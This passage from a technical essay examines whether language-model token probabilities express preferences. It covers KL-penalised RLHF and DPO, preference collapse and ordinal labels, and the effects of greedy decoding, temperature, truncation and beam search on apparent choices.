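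If the reference model gives every answer the same probability, the penalty reduces to the entropy bonus discussed earlier, with $\beta$ in place of $\eta$, and the new probabilities are a softmax of the rewards. Real reference models are far from uniform. Suppose one gives a probability of 0.6 to a common answer, 0.1 to a better answer, and 0.3 in total to the remaining answers. The better answer has a reward of 1, and all the others have a reward of 0.

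At $\beta=1$, the common answer's weight stays at 0.60 and the better answer's rises from 0.10 to $0.1\times e=0.27$. The worse answer is still more than twice as probable, even though training has worked perfectly. At $\beta=0.5$, the better answer's weight is $0.1\times e^2=0.74$, which makes it the more probable one. The table gives the probabilities after rescaling and adds $\beta=0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

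| Model | Common answer | Better answer | Log-odds, better over common | Change from reference | Change times β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 | – | – |
| Trained, β = 1 | 0.51 | 0.23 | −0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained, β = 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.9996 | 8.21 | 10 | 1 |

The rewards are the same in all three trained models, but the log-odds gap ranges from −0.79 to 8.21. Someone who read these gaps as utilities would conclude that the first model prefers the common answer and the last overwhelmingly prefers the other answer.

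### The log-ratio carries the reward

The last column of the table recovers the true reward difference of 1 every time. It uses the log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability in the trained model to its probability in the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta$ times this log-ratio the implicit reward. Calculating it requires both models' probabilities, even though their paper's subtitle describes a language model as "secretly a reward model".

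Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes neither the annotators' predicted choices nor the best distribution. Implicit rewards, like logits, can therefore be compared only within a prompt.

At the optimum, training does not change the relative probabilities of two answers with equal reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a rule that a dialogue system must never produce a curse word. The ideal distribution gives zero probability to every answer that contains a curse and keeps the relative probabilities of all the others. If the reference model was six times as likely to give one clean answer as another, so is the final model, even though both answers satisfy the rule. The same applies to training on mathematics or programming, where the reward is often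 the same for every correct answer.

This is a problem for reading logits as utilities. In a forced choice, the trained model's log-odds gap is the reference model's gap plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. Buchanan and Foster allow for a constant preference for a label, which would remove any part of the reference gap that is the same in every prompt, but not a part that varies with the options, such as how often people write about each of them. Subtracting that part requires the reference model, and converting the rest into units of reward also requires $\beta$. The $\beta$ in the training code may not be enough. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference model, so the effective $\beta$ depends on when the developers stopped.

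One objection to using the log-ratio to measure a model's preferences is that the decoder samples from the trained model's probabilities and doesn't use the reference model. If a preference is a disposition to choose, it doesn't matter whether the disposition came from pretraining or from rewards, just as a person's taste for tea is hers even if she got it from her parents.

A model may favour those two words only because people so often open answers with them. On this view, the habit still counts as one of the model's preferences. The view is consistent, but anyone who holds it has to give up the idea that the size of a gap in probability reflects how good the options are, because part of every gap then comes from how common a phrase is.

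Korbak and colleagues instead read the same formula as Bayes' rule. They treat the reference model as the prior, meaning the probabilities before new evidence, and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the strength of the evidence that an answer is good. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the updated probabilities. On this reading, the trained model is still a forecaster, but it now predicts text on the assumption that the text is good. In the example at $\beta=1$, the evidence favours the better answer by a factor of 2.7, which isn't enough to overcome prior odds of six to one against it. An agent that trades reward against a penalty would output the same probabilities as a forecaster that updates on evidence, so we can't tell from the probabilities which description is right.

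### Do trained models rank preferred answers higher?

Rafailov and colleagues used the log-ratio to simplify training. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model so that its implicit rewards predict the annotators' labels. If annotators preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

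where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns log-odds into a probability. The loss falls when $y_w$ gains on $y_l$ relative to the reference model, whether or not $y_w$ ends up more probable.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the other one. On the Alpaca Farm dataset, four preference-trained models of about 7 billion parameters scored between 40 and 42 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Part of the reason is that preferred answers tend to be longer, and each additional token lowers an answer's probability. After a correction for length, the models scored 53 or 54 percent.

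Some of these errors would remain after perfect training, as in the example at $\beta=1$. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated the ranking accuracy that each model would reach at the optimum. If a share $\alpha$ of annotators prefers $y_w$, the optimal odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

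Without the length correction, the median ideal accuracy across a range of $\beta$ values was 93 percent for one model and 99 percent for the other three. The reference model's probabilities alone therefore don't explain most of the errors, and training must have stopped far from the optimum.

The DPO loss helps to explain why. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, the loss fell steadily, but mainly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. At $\beta=0.1$, the loss on any pair starts at 0.69. If the wrong answer is six times as probable as the right one under the reference model, the order flips once the loss falls to 0.61. If the log-odds gap is 50, which can happen when one answer is dozens of tokens longer, the loss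 has to fall to 0.007.

These percentages describe an older generation of models, from 2023 and 2024. Training can also improve a model's answers even when ranking accuracy stays low, because the model may misrank two answers that it would be unlikely to write itself. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a model's own answers to those of another model. Both rose early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

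### When the preferred answer loses probability

DPO can also widen the gap between two answers while making both less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Unintentional Unalignment* with single-token answers, which rules out length as the cause. They gave small models a statement and trained them, on one prompt at a time, to prefer one reply to another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

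This happens because the network computes each token's logit by multiplying the entries in its list of numbers for the text so far by the matching entries in the token's list, then adding up the results. Suppose each list has two entries, the first for how negative a word is and the second for how ordinary it is, with (3, 1) for "No", (4, 0) for "Never" and (−3, 1) for "Yes". The quickest way to raise "No" relative to "Never" is to shift the text's list by the difference between their lists, (−1, 1). That changes the logit of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −4 and of "Yes" by +4. The gap between "No" and "Never" grows by 2, as intended, but "Yes" gains the most because the shift lowers the text's entry for negativity, which the two trained words share.

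Razin and colleagues found the same effect in safety training. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a set of such requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Many of the training pairs consisted of two similar answers, and removing the pairs whose answers were most alike prevented the drop.

Forced-choice experiments can hide this problem because researchers usually look only at the offered labels. If they offered OLMo-1B only "No" and "Never" after this training, they would find a stronger preference for "No" than before, even though the model had almost stopped producing "No".

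### How a slim majority becomes near-certainty

Preference training can also exaggerate small differences in what annotators prefer. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a case in which 51 percent of annotators prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer the other. A perfect reward model scores the first answer slightly higher, and a language model trained only to maximise reward then gives that answer every time. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this effect, in which minority preferences almost disappear.

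A KL penalty weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If the reference model is evenly split, Chen and colleagues' formula reproduces the annotators' shares exactly at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.1$, it raises the annotators' odds to the tenth power, so a majority of 51 percent becomes a probability of 60 percent, and a majority of 73 percent becomes 99.995 percent. If the reference model isn't evenly split, the formula also multiplies the result by the reference model's odds.

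Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1. The best distribution is then proportional to $e^{r}$, as shown in the earlier derivation of softmax, and it reproduces the Bradley–Terry choice probabilities. They tested a variant restricted to responses that resemble natural language, and measured the distance between the language model's probabilities and the reward model's. Compared with standard training, the variant reduced this distance from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

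Whether a model's probabilities should match the shares of annotators who prefer each answer is debatable. Wagner and Abend's analysis implies that concentrating on one answer may be the right response to a question. They argue that sampling from the population's opinions hides disagreement, because if a tenth of people think the Earth is flat, a tenth of users will be told so with full confidence. They prefer a single answer that describes the range of opinion. Under either policy, annotators may have only a mild preference for an answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.99. In Xiao and colleagues' version, that probability measures how many annotators agree, not how much they care.

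### Ordinal labels and cardinal values

Most preference data records only which answer the rater preferred. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no training algorithm can always identify the model a developer would most prefer from such data. Suppose one candidate model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another improves the style of the answers to two other prompts. One developer cares far more about the medical error, while a second cares more about style. Both would label every pair of answers the same way, so any algorithm that uses only the labels must choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them.

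Developers use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how strong preferences are from such labels, but the estimates are based on how often annotators choose one text over another, which measures the reliability of a preference and not its strength. Whitfill and Slocum point out that annotators would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake as reliably as they would choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model would give both improvements the same value. They add that a typical dataset contains only one comparison of each pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency. This second objection is weaker because a reward model can pool evidence from many similar pairs, but pooling doesn't resolve the first objection.

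Their alternative is to ask annotators how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The amounts clustered more tightly than the logistic distribution that, on their reading, the Bradley–Terry model implies. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with a mean squared error 56 percent lower than that of a model trained on ordinary labels. This suggests the amounts contain information the labels lack, though a model trained on amounts has an obvious advantage at predicting them. The annotators also didn't pay anything, so the amounts they gave may differ from what they would really pay.

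The theorem is about a developer's preferences over models, so it doesn't show that a trained model lacks cardinal utilities, but it does remove one reason to expect them. If the labels don't determine how much a gain on one prompt is worth compared with a gain on another, any consistent scale across prompts must come from something else, such as pretraining or the way the network generalises.

When annotators differ, the labels may not show even which answer has the higher average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least two types of annotator, no algorithm can reliably learn this unless it knows who gave each label. In the earlier example, someone prefers x by 1 on 73 percent of occasions and y by 4 on the rest. If the occasions are instead different annotators, y is again better by 0.35 on average. But if each annotator chooses with logistic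 noise, x wins 54 percent of the comparisons, the same share as in a population where everyone prefers x by 0.15.

### Annotators, reward models and models' choices

In this example, three things could be called "the preference" between x and y. The annotators' average reward favours y. A reward model fitted to their pooled labels scores x higher by 0.15. The language model's choice depends on that reward model, the reference model and $\beta$. If the reference model favours y by three to one, the trained model at its optimum picks x with probability 0.28 when $\beta=1$ and 0.61 when $\beta=0.1$, counting only these two answers. At $\beta=1$ the trained model favours y, as the annotators' average does, but only because the reference model happened to favour y.

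The labels may not express the annotators' own preferences either. Companies give annotators pages of instructions. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his RLHF course, Lambert asks whether annotators follow these instructions or their own values. He also notes that people's preferences shift during labelling and depend on how the interface frames the comparison. In two early RLHF projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed on 68 and 72 percent of comparisons. Companies rarely publish the data, so outsiders can seldom trace how instructions affect labels and how labels affect behaviour. Lambert describes this link as largely unaudited.

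The formula for the optimum also applies only to the prompts used in training. When a researcher asks a model to choose between two portfolios, or between saving a forest and curing a disease, quite possibly no annotator has compared those options and no reward model has scored them. The model still answers, and the probability of its answer depends on how training on other prompts generalized to this one, and perhaps on the persona the prompt evokes. No theorem about the optimum guarantees that such answers will be consistent with one another.

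## What do greedy decoding and temperature do to a choice?

When a researcher asks a model to choose between x and y, the network assigns a probability to each option. The decoder turns these probabilities into a single answer, and each decoding rule keeps a different part of the information in them. The effects are easiest to follow when the choice is a single token, such as "A" or "B".

### Greedy decoding as a choice function

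A choice function selects one option from every menu. Greedy decoding turns a network's probabilities into a choice function because it always returns the label with the highest probability. It returns "A" whether the split is 51/49, 73/27 or 99/1. The corresponding log-odds are 0.04, 1 and 4.6, so a tiny change in the logits could reverse the 51/49 choice but not the 99/1 choice.

The lost margins matter when a researcher measures how a choice responds to a change. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, imagine a model choosing between two brands of diapers, Pampers and Huggies, before and after Pampers cuts its price. The greedy answer switches to Pampers if the probability of Pampers rises from 0.49 to 0.51, but stays with Huggies if it rises from 0.01 to 0.49. The second shift is more than fifty times as large in log-odds (4.56 versus 0.08).

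Greedy answers can also make a model look more incoherent than it is, because they don't show how close each choice was. Suppose the greedy answers rank x over y, y over z, and z over x. The same cycle could come from three 51/49 splits, where changing one gap by 0.05 would remove it, or from three 99/1 splits, where the preferences are strongly inconsistent.

### Temperature rescales every gap

Temperature divides all the logits, and therefore the gaps between them, by the same number. In the running example, a temperature of 0.5 increases the gap from 1 to 2 and changes the 73/27 split to 88/12. A temperature of 2 reduces the gap to 0.5 and changes the split to 62/38. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "A" approaches 1, which is why software treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding.

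| Split at temperature 1 | Log-odds gap | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 0.04 | 100/0 | 52/48 | 50.5/49.5 |
| 73/27 | 1.00 | 100/0 | 88/12 | 62/38 |
| 99/1 | 4.60 | 100/0 | 99.99/0.01 | 91/9 |

No positive temperature changes the order of the options within a prompt, or the ratio between two gaps. Buchanan and Foster's estimates of risk aversion come from such a ratio, so they would be the same at any temperature. The absolute size of a gap is another matter. If we use their assumption that a logit is $\kappa$ times a utility $V$, plus a constant, then at temperature $T$

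$$\log\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})}=\frac{\kappa}{T}\,(V_A-V_B)$$

Doubling $\kappa$ and $T$ together doesn't change the probabilities. Someone who sees only an 88/12 split can't tell whether the logit gap is 1 at a temperature of 0.5 or 2 at a temperature of 1. A researcher who knows the temperature can multiply it by the observed log-odds to recover the logit gap, but $\kappa$ is still unknown. So if one model splits 88/12 and another splits 73/27 on the same question, the first doesn't necessarily have the stronger preference, even if both ran at the same temperature.

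Temperature 1 is special for forecasts because pretraining fits the probabilities to text at that setting. If 73 percent of documents continue with "A", decoding at temperature 0.5 overstates that share, giving "A" a probability of 88 percent. Temperature 1 has no special status for utilities, because the unit of utility is arbitrary.

Low temperatures cause a practical problem for researchers who estimate logit gaps by counting sampled answers. At a temperature of 0.25, a model with a logit gap of 1 picks the preferred answer 98.2 percent of the time, and a model with a gap of 2 picks it 99.97 percent of the time. A hundred runs will usually give 100 identical answers for the larger gap, which is consistent with any gap of 2 or more.

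The order of the options is also guaranteed to stay the same only within a single prompt. Suppose a researcher asks about x and y in three wordings, and the log-odds in favour of x are 4, −0.5 and −0.5. At temperature 1, the model picks x with probabilities of 0.98, 0.38 and 0.38, which average 0.58, so x comes out ahead. Under greedy decoding, the model picks y in two of the three wordings, so y comes out ahead.

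### Truncation, ties and stray tokens

Many decoders remove unlikely tokens before they sample. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The decoder then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) lists the recommended settings for the Qwen3 models as a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20. If the decoder applies the temperature first, these settings eliminate the weaker of two options whenever its probability at temperature 1 is below about 15 percent. An 86/14 split therefore becomes 100/0, and a researcher who counts answers would never see the weaker option.

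Truncation can also make a model violate independence of irrelevant alternatives when the network itself doesn't. Suppose "A" and "B" have logits of 2 and 1, and p is 0.7. "A" has a probability of 0.73, which exceeds 0.7, so the decoder drops "B" and always returns "A". If an inferior option "C" is added with a logit of 0 and the other logits stay the same, the probability of "A" falls to 0.67. That is below 0.7, so the decoder keeps "B" as well, and the chance that it returns "B" rises from 0 to 27 percent.

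Greedy decoding can make a tie look like a strict preference. When two labels have equal logits, the software uses some rule to choose one, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. Computers store logits with limited precision, which makes exact ties more common. In bfloat16, a widely used 16-bit format, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can turn a 51/49 split into an exact tie.

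At high temperatures, tokens outside the menu can take up much of the probability. Suppose the vocabulary contains 100,000 other tokens, each with a logit of −15. Their combined probability is 0.3 percent at temperature 1, 44 percent at 1.5, and 93 percent at 2. Raising the temperature shrinks the large gap between each of these tokens and the two labels, and there are so many of them that their small probabilities add up. A researcher who reads the probabilities can still discard the other tokens and rescale those of the two labels, but one who samples will get mostly gibberish. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 10 and found that models often failed to put their answer in the required format.

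### When the same prompt gives different probabilities

Hydari and Iqbal point out that the probabilities themselves can change between runs, before any sampling. Servers process prompts from many users in batches, and the make-up of a batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different logit. Numerical precision can also change the logits, as can routing in models that send each token to only some of their subnetworks.

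Users can't usually remove this variation by fixing the random seed, the starting value for the decoder's pseudo-random numbers. The same probabilities with the same seed give the same token, but the seed doesn't affect how a company's server computes the probabilities. Sun and Zhang found that GPT-4o's probabilities varied across runs of the same prompt even at temperature 0.

These changes matter most near a tie. Lowering a log-odds gap by 0.1 turns a 51/49 split into 48.5/51.5 and reverses the greedy answer, but it hardly moves a 99/1 split. Greedy answers that differ from run to run therefore suggest that the options are close. However, a model that gives the same answer every time may just be running on a more stable server.

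### The mode, the distribution or the mean

Suppose the 73/27 split is stable. Researchers disagree about which part of it, if any, expresses the preference.

The simplest view is that a model prefers its most probable answer, the mode of the distribution. If sampling only adds noise to a choice, greedy decoding removes the noise. Wagner and Abend also favour the mode in their account of question answering. The mode gives an order of preference but does not measure its strength.

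Sun and Zhang favour using the whole distribution. They compare the probabilities to latent utility and to the intensity of a preference, but they also call them "model belief" and suggest reading them as the model's estimates of market shares. These interpretations differ, because a market share measures what proportion of buyers choose a product, not how much each buyer wants it. The case for using the whole distribution is stronger if randomising is part of the agent's goal, as in the model with an entropy bonus.

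Taking the mean requires numerical answers. If a model rates x and y from 1 to 9, we can weight each score by its probability and compare the averages. But averaging assumes that the scores are cardinal, meaning that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 8 to 9.

### What recorded probabilities add

Sun and Zhang compared GPT-4o's token probabilities with its sampled choices. They told the model that it was in a shop and asked it to buy Pampers, Huggies or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents per diaper, and the price of Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. They ran each of the 16 prompts 1,000 times at temperature 1, and recorded both the brand chosen and the probabilities at the first token that identified a brand.

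Sun and Zhang prove that, at temperature 1 and without truncation, the recorded probabilities average out to the long-run choice rates. In their experiment, the demand curve estimated from probabilities was almost indistinguishable from the one estimated from choices. But the probabilities varied much less between runs, with an average variance of 0.0046 against 0.1109 for choices. They needed 5 runs per price with probabilities and 93 with choices to estimate price sensitivity to within 10 percent with 95 percent confidence.

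Their probabilities varied mainly because the model first wrote a few words, such as "I would choose" or "Based on the information provided", which affected what came next. When the answer is a single token and the server is stable, reading its probability once gives the exact value. Estimating a 73 percent choice rate to within one percentage point by sampling would take about 7,600 runs.

This is a convincing argument for recording probabilities where a company makes them available. It doesn't settle whether the probabilities are preferences, because accuracy was measured against the model's own choice rate at temperature 1. Some changes in probability also may not reflect changes in utility. Demand for Pampers generally fell as the price rose, but it rose slightly at 35 and 40 cents. Sun and Zhang suggest that round numbers may be more common in text, which would affect the probability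 without making an expensive diaper more desirable.

### Why the mean beats the mode for LLM judges

Developers often use one language model to judge other models' answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mode of this distribution with its mean for four such judges. The judges scored answers separately, scored them in pairs or picked the better of two. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the human label, and a tie counted as half correct. The mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons, though the comparisons overlap in models and data.

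Most of the mean's advantage over the mode comes from ties. When GPT-4o scored answers separately from 1 to 9, without writing an explanation first, the mean was right on 88.0 percent of the pairs in the RewardBench benchmark and the mode on 84.0 percent. The mode tied on 17 percent of pairs, and the mean was right on 72 percent of those. Since a tie counts as half right, ties account for $0.17\times(72-50)=3.7$ of the 4.0 points between the methods. The margins that greedy decoding discards therefore contain information about which answer people prefer.

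The result doesn't show that the scores are cardinal. Wang and colleagues also tried a rule for the judges that uses only the order of the scores. It compares two answers by the probability that a score drawn for one exceeds a score drawn for the other. This rule was right on 87.8 percent of the same pairs, almost the same as the mean.

The result also doesn't show that the mean is the judge's own preference, since the test measured agreement with people. A version of the mean that penalises uncertain scores did slightly better still on that test, at 88.4 percent. The penalty improves the prediction of human labels, but it's hard to see why it would make the score a more faithful report of what GPT-4o prefers.

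For a choice between two labels, it makes little difference whether a researcher uses the mean or the mode. If the researcher first averages the probabilities over both orders of the options, the two always pick the same winner, and the mean adds only the margin. Even the margin may be uninformative if the model reasons before it answers. When GPT-4o picked the better of two answers, writing a brief explanation first nearly always settled its verdict, reducing the verdict's average standard deviation from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

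### Asking for the distribution in words

A model can also write out a distribution. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models a traveller, a departure airport and a list of 300 destinations, and asked for the probability of each likely destination. The models generate these percentages as text, so they are not token probabilities.

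Decoding had little effect on the spread of destinations that Llama-3.3-70B gave for trips from Indianapolis. Huang and colleagues pooled 20 of its answers and found 32 different destinations at a temperature of 0.2 and 27 under greedy decoding. The average number of destinations per traveller was 17.8 at the low temperature and 17.6 under greedy decoding. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 reduced the combined share of the top five destinations from 57 to 49 percent. One would expect a small effect, because greedy decoding picks the most probable text, and that text can itself describe a wide spread.

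In a pilot study, they asked the same model 300 times to name just one destination. At a temperature of 0.2, it named Chicago O'Hare every time. At temperature 1, it named O'Hare in 97 percent of runs and Chicago Midway in the other 3 percent. These results are consistent, because a 97/3 split is a log-odds gap of 3.5, and dividing that by 0.2 gives 17.4. If each airport were a single token, Midway would therefore appear about once in 35 million runs at the lower temperature. The written distributions, by contrast, covered about 35 airports, and the most likely one typically got only about 17 percent.

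Huang and colleagues conclude that sampling single choices fails to capture the distribution, and that the percentages the model writes express its beliefs. The sampled choices do differ from the written percentages, but that isn't obviously a failure. As with Wagner and Abend's coin, the best single guess can be the same every time even when the forecast is spread over many outcomes. The written percentages may well forecast what travellers do, but they would be a poor guide to what this model does when it has to choose.

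### Is sampling the model's choice?

When a decoder samples from a 73/27 split, the logits are the same whether "A" or "B" comes up. Gu and colleagues describe the random draw as "external to the model", and the network usually has no information about the temperature either. On this view, the network's contribution ends with the logits, even though it is natural to say that the model chose y when "B" comes up.

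The opposing view is that the agent is the whole system, including the decoder. Reinforcement learning generates answers by sampling and rewards some of them, so training could in principle teach a network to use the decoder's randomness. If the best policy were to pick x half the time, the network could learn to give "A" and "B" equal logits so that sampling picks each equally often.

Gu and colleagues tested whether models can use it in this way. They told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. If a model follows this policy perfectly, an attacker who knows the policy succeeds 75 percent of the time. Over 1,024 separate calls per model, each model inspected one server so rarely that such an attacker would have succeeded between 96.6 and 99.9 percent of the time.

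They also measured token probabilities directly by asking models to pick a random digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. OLMo3-7B-Think put 69 percent of its probability on "3" and 0.02 percent on "1". The pretrained model it came from spread its probability much more evenly, with every digit between 5.7 and 13.6 percent. Qwen3-8B showed a similar contrast, with 66 percent on one digit after post-training. This fits the earlier account that post-training concentrates probability on one answer, although two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule.

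In tests on Qwen3 models, no setting of temperature, top-p or top-k produced samples that passed a statistical test for the requested distribution. Temperature is a poor remedy because bringing OLMo's probabilities for "3" and "1" within 10 percent of each other would take a temperature of about 85, which would put nearly all the probability on tokens that aren't digits. But when Gu and colleagues put random numbers in the prompts, Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more could convert them into evenly distributed digits.

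An even split is also the easiest random policy for a network to carry out, because equal logits give equal probabilities at every temperature. To choose x 73 percent of the time, the network would need a logit gap of 1 at temperature 1 but only 0.5 at temperature 0.5. Without information about the temperature, it can't reliably produce that 73 percent rate, however accurately it represents the goal.

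These failures are evidence against reading a 73/27 split as a deliberate policy of mixing, but weaker evidence against a random utility model, which doesn't require the agent to control its own noise. People are also bad at producing random sequences, and economists still estimate utilities from how often people choose each option.

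## What changes when the option is a whole answer?

A choice between "A" and "B" takes one token, but people mostly ask models for sentences, plans or essays. The network never scores such an answer as a whole. It gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and the probability of the full text is the product of these:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

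This is the chain rule of probability. The last token in the product is a marker that ends the text, so the product includes the chance of stopping there.

Suppose someone asks a model how to get to the coast. The first token is "Take" with probability 0.6 or "Drive" with probability 0.4. After "Take", the model is equally likely to continue with "the bus", "the train" or "the ferry", so each answer has a probability of 0.2. After "Drive", it continues with "there" 90 percent of the time, so "Drive there" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The remaining 0.04 goes to "Drive down".

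Greedy decoding starts with "Take", which has a probability of 0.6 against 0.4 for "Drive", and ends with an answer that has a probability of 0.2. "Drive there" is almost twice as probable, but choosing "Take" as the first token ruled it out. So greedy decoding may not return the most probable whole answer, although it does return the most probable single label.

Checking every possible text isn't feasible. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5\times10^{93}$ texts of 20 tokens. As a compromise, beam search keeps several partial texts at each step instead of one. With a width of two, meaning two partial texts per step, it would keep both "Take" and "Drive" and find "Drive there". A width of two to five is usually enough, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), though sampling is now more common for open-ended text.

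Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often these shortcuts miss the most probable output. They found the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences under one translation model. Adding a token can't raise a text's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was less probable than the best complete one found so far. Greedy decoding missed the most probable translation for 73.6 percent of the sentences. Beam search missed it for 57.7 percent at a width of 10 and still missed it for 53.6 percent at a width of 100.

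### Cooling tokens and cooling answers

Lowering the temperature never changes the order of two single-token options, but it can change the order of whole answers. At a temperature of 0.5, the decoder squares the probabilities at each token and rescales them. "Take" rises from 0.60 to 0.69 at the first token, and "Drive there", the most probable answer, falls from 0.36 to 0.30. At a temperature of 0.25, "Drive there" falls to 0.16 and each "Take" answer rises to 0.28, which reverses their order.

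To sharpen the distribution over answers, one has to square the probabilities of the whole texts and then rescale them.

| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 per token | Whole texts squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the bus" | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| "Take the train" | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| "Take the ferry" | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| "Drive there" | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| "Drive down" | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
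| All answers starting with "Take" | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Per-token cooling adds the probabilities of the continuations and then squares the sum, so "Take" gets a weight of $(0.2+0.2+0.2)^2=0.36$. Squaring whole texts squares each probability before adding, which gives "Take" only $0.2^2+0.2^2+0.2^2=0.12$, because probability split among three answers then counts for less than the same total in one answer. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two methods generally give different distributions, and they call the belief that the methods are equivalent a common misconception.

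In a random utility model, sampling at temperature 1 is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the log-probability of each whole text and picking the text with the highest total. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts and renormalizing them would halve that noise. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 isn't equivalent, because it halves separate noise at each token. So even if the log-probabilities of texts were utilities, a low temperature wouldn't show the same preferences with less error.

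Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, give an example with three actions, "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door". Each has a probability of 0.3, and irrelevant answers share the remaining 0.1. If the irrelevant answers all start with the same token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 to get rid of them gives each "tap" action 39 percent and "close door" only 20 percent. "Close door" falls behind only because the other two actions start with the same word. An experimenter who saw only the answers sampled at the lower temperature could easily mistake this for a preference for tapping.

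Sharpening whole texts seems to help with some tasks that have correct answers. Exact sampling from the sharpened distribution is impractical, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly picking a random point in a draft, regenerating everything after it, and accepting or rejecting the new version by a rule that favours more probable texts. They raised whole-text probabilities to the fourth power and compared the results with per-token sampling at a temperature of 0.25. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the pretrained model Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 49.6 percent right at temperature 1, 69.0 percent with per-token cooling and 74.8 percent with whole-text sharpening. Reinforcement learning on similar problems brought it to 78.5 percent. The sharpening required generating almost nine times as many tokens, although *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a sampler for the same distribution that is 7 to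 40 times faster.

The gain doesn't appear in every test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's sampler to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. With the sampler, the model scored 13.8 percent on the 2025 problems and 10.0 percent on the 2022 to 2024 problems, compared with 13.3 and 11.1 percent under greedy decoding. The share of responses without a final answer was 22.4 percent with the sampler and 12.2 percent with ordinary sampling.

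Most tokens in a text are nearly certain, so the decoding method matters mainly at a few uncertain points, such as the choice between "Take" and "Drive". Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the sharpened distribution departs from the original mainly at a small number of clustered, uncertain positions. A researcher studying how decoding affects a written choice should therefore look for the tokens where the answer could go either way.

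### Why the most probable text can be a bad one

The most probable text can be a bad one, which is evidence against treating whole-text probability as a measure of preference. Stahlberg and Byrne scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Translations found by beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3, while the most probable translations, found by exact search, scored 2.1. For 51.8 percent of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty.

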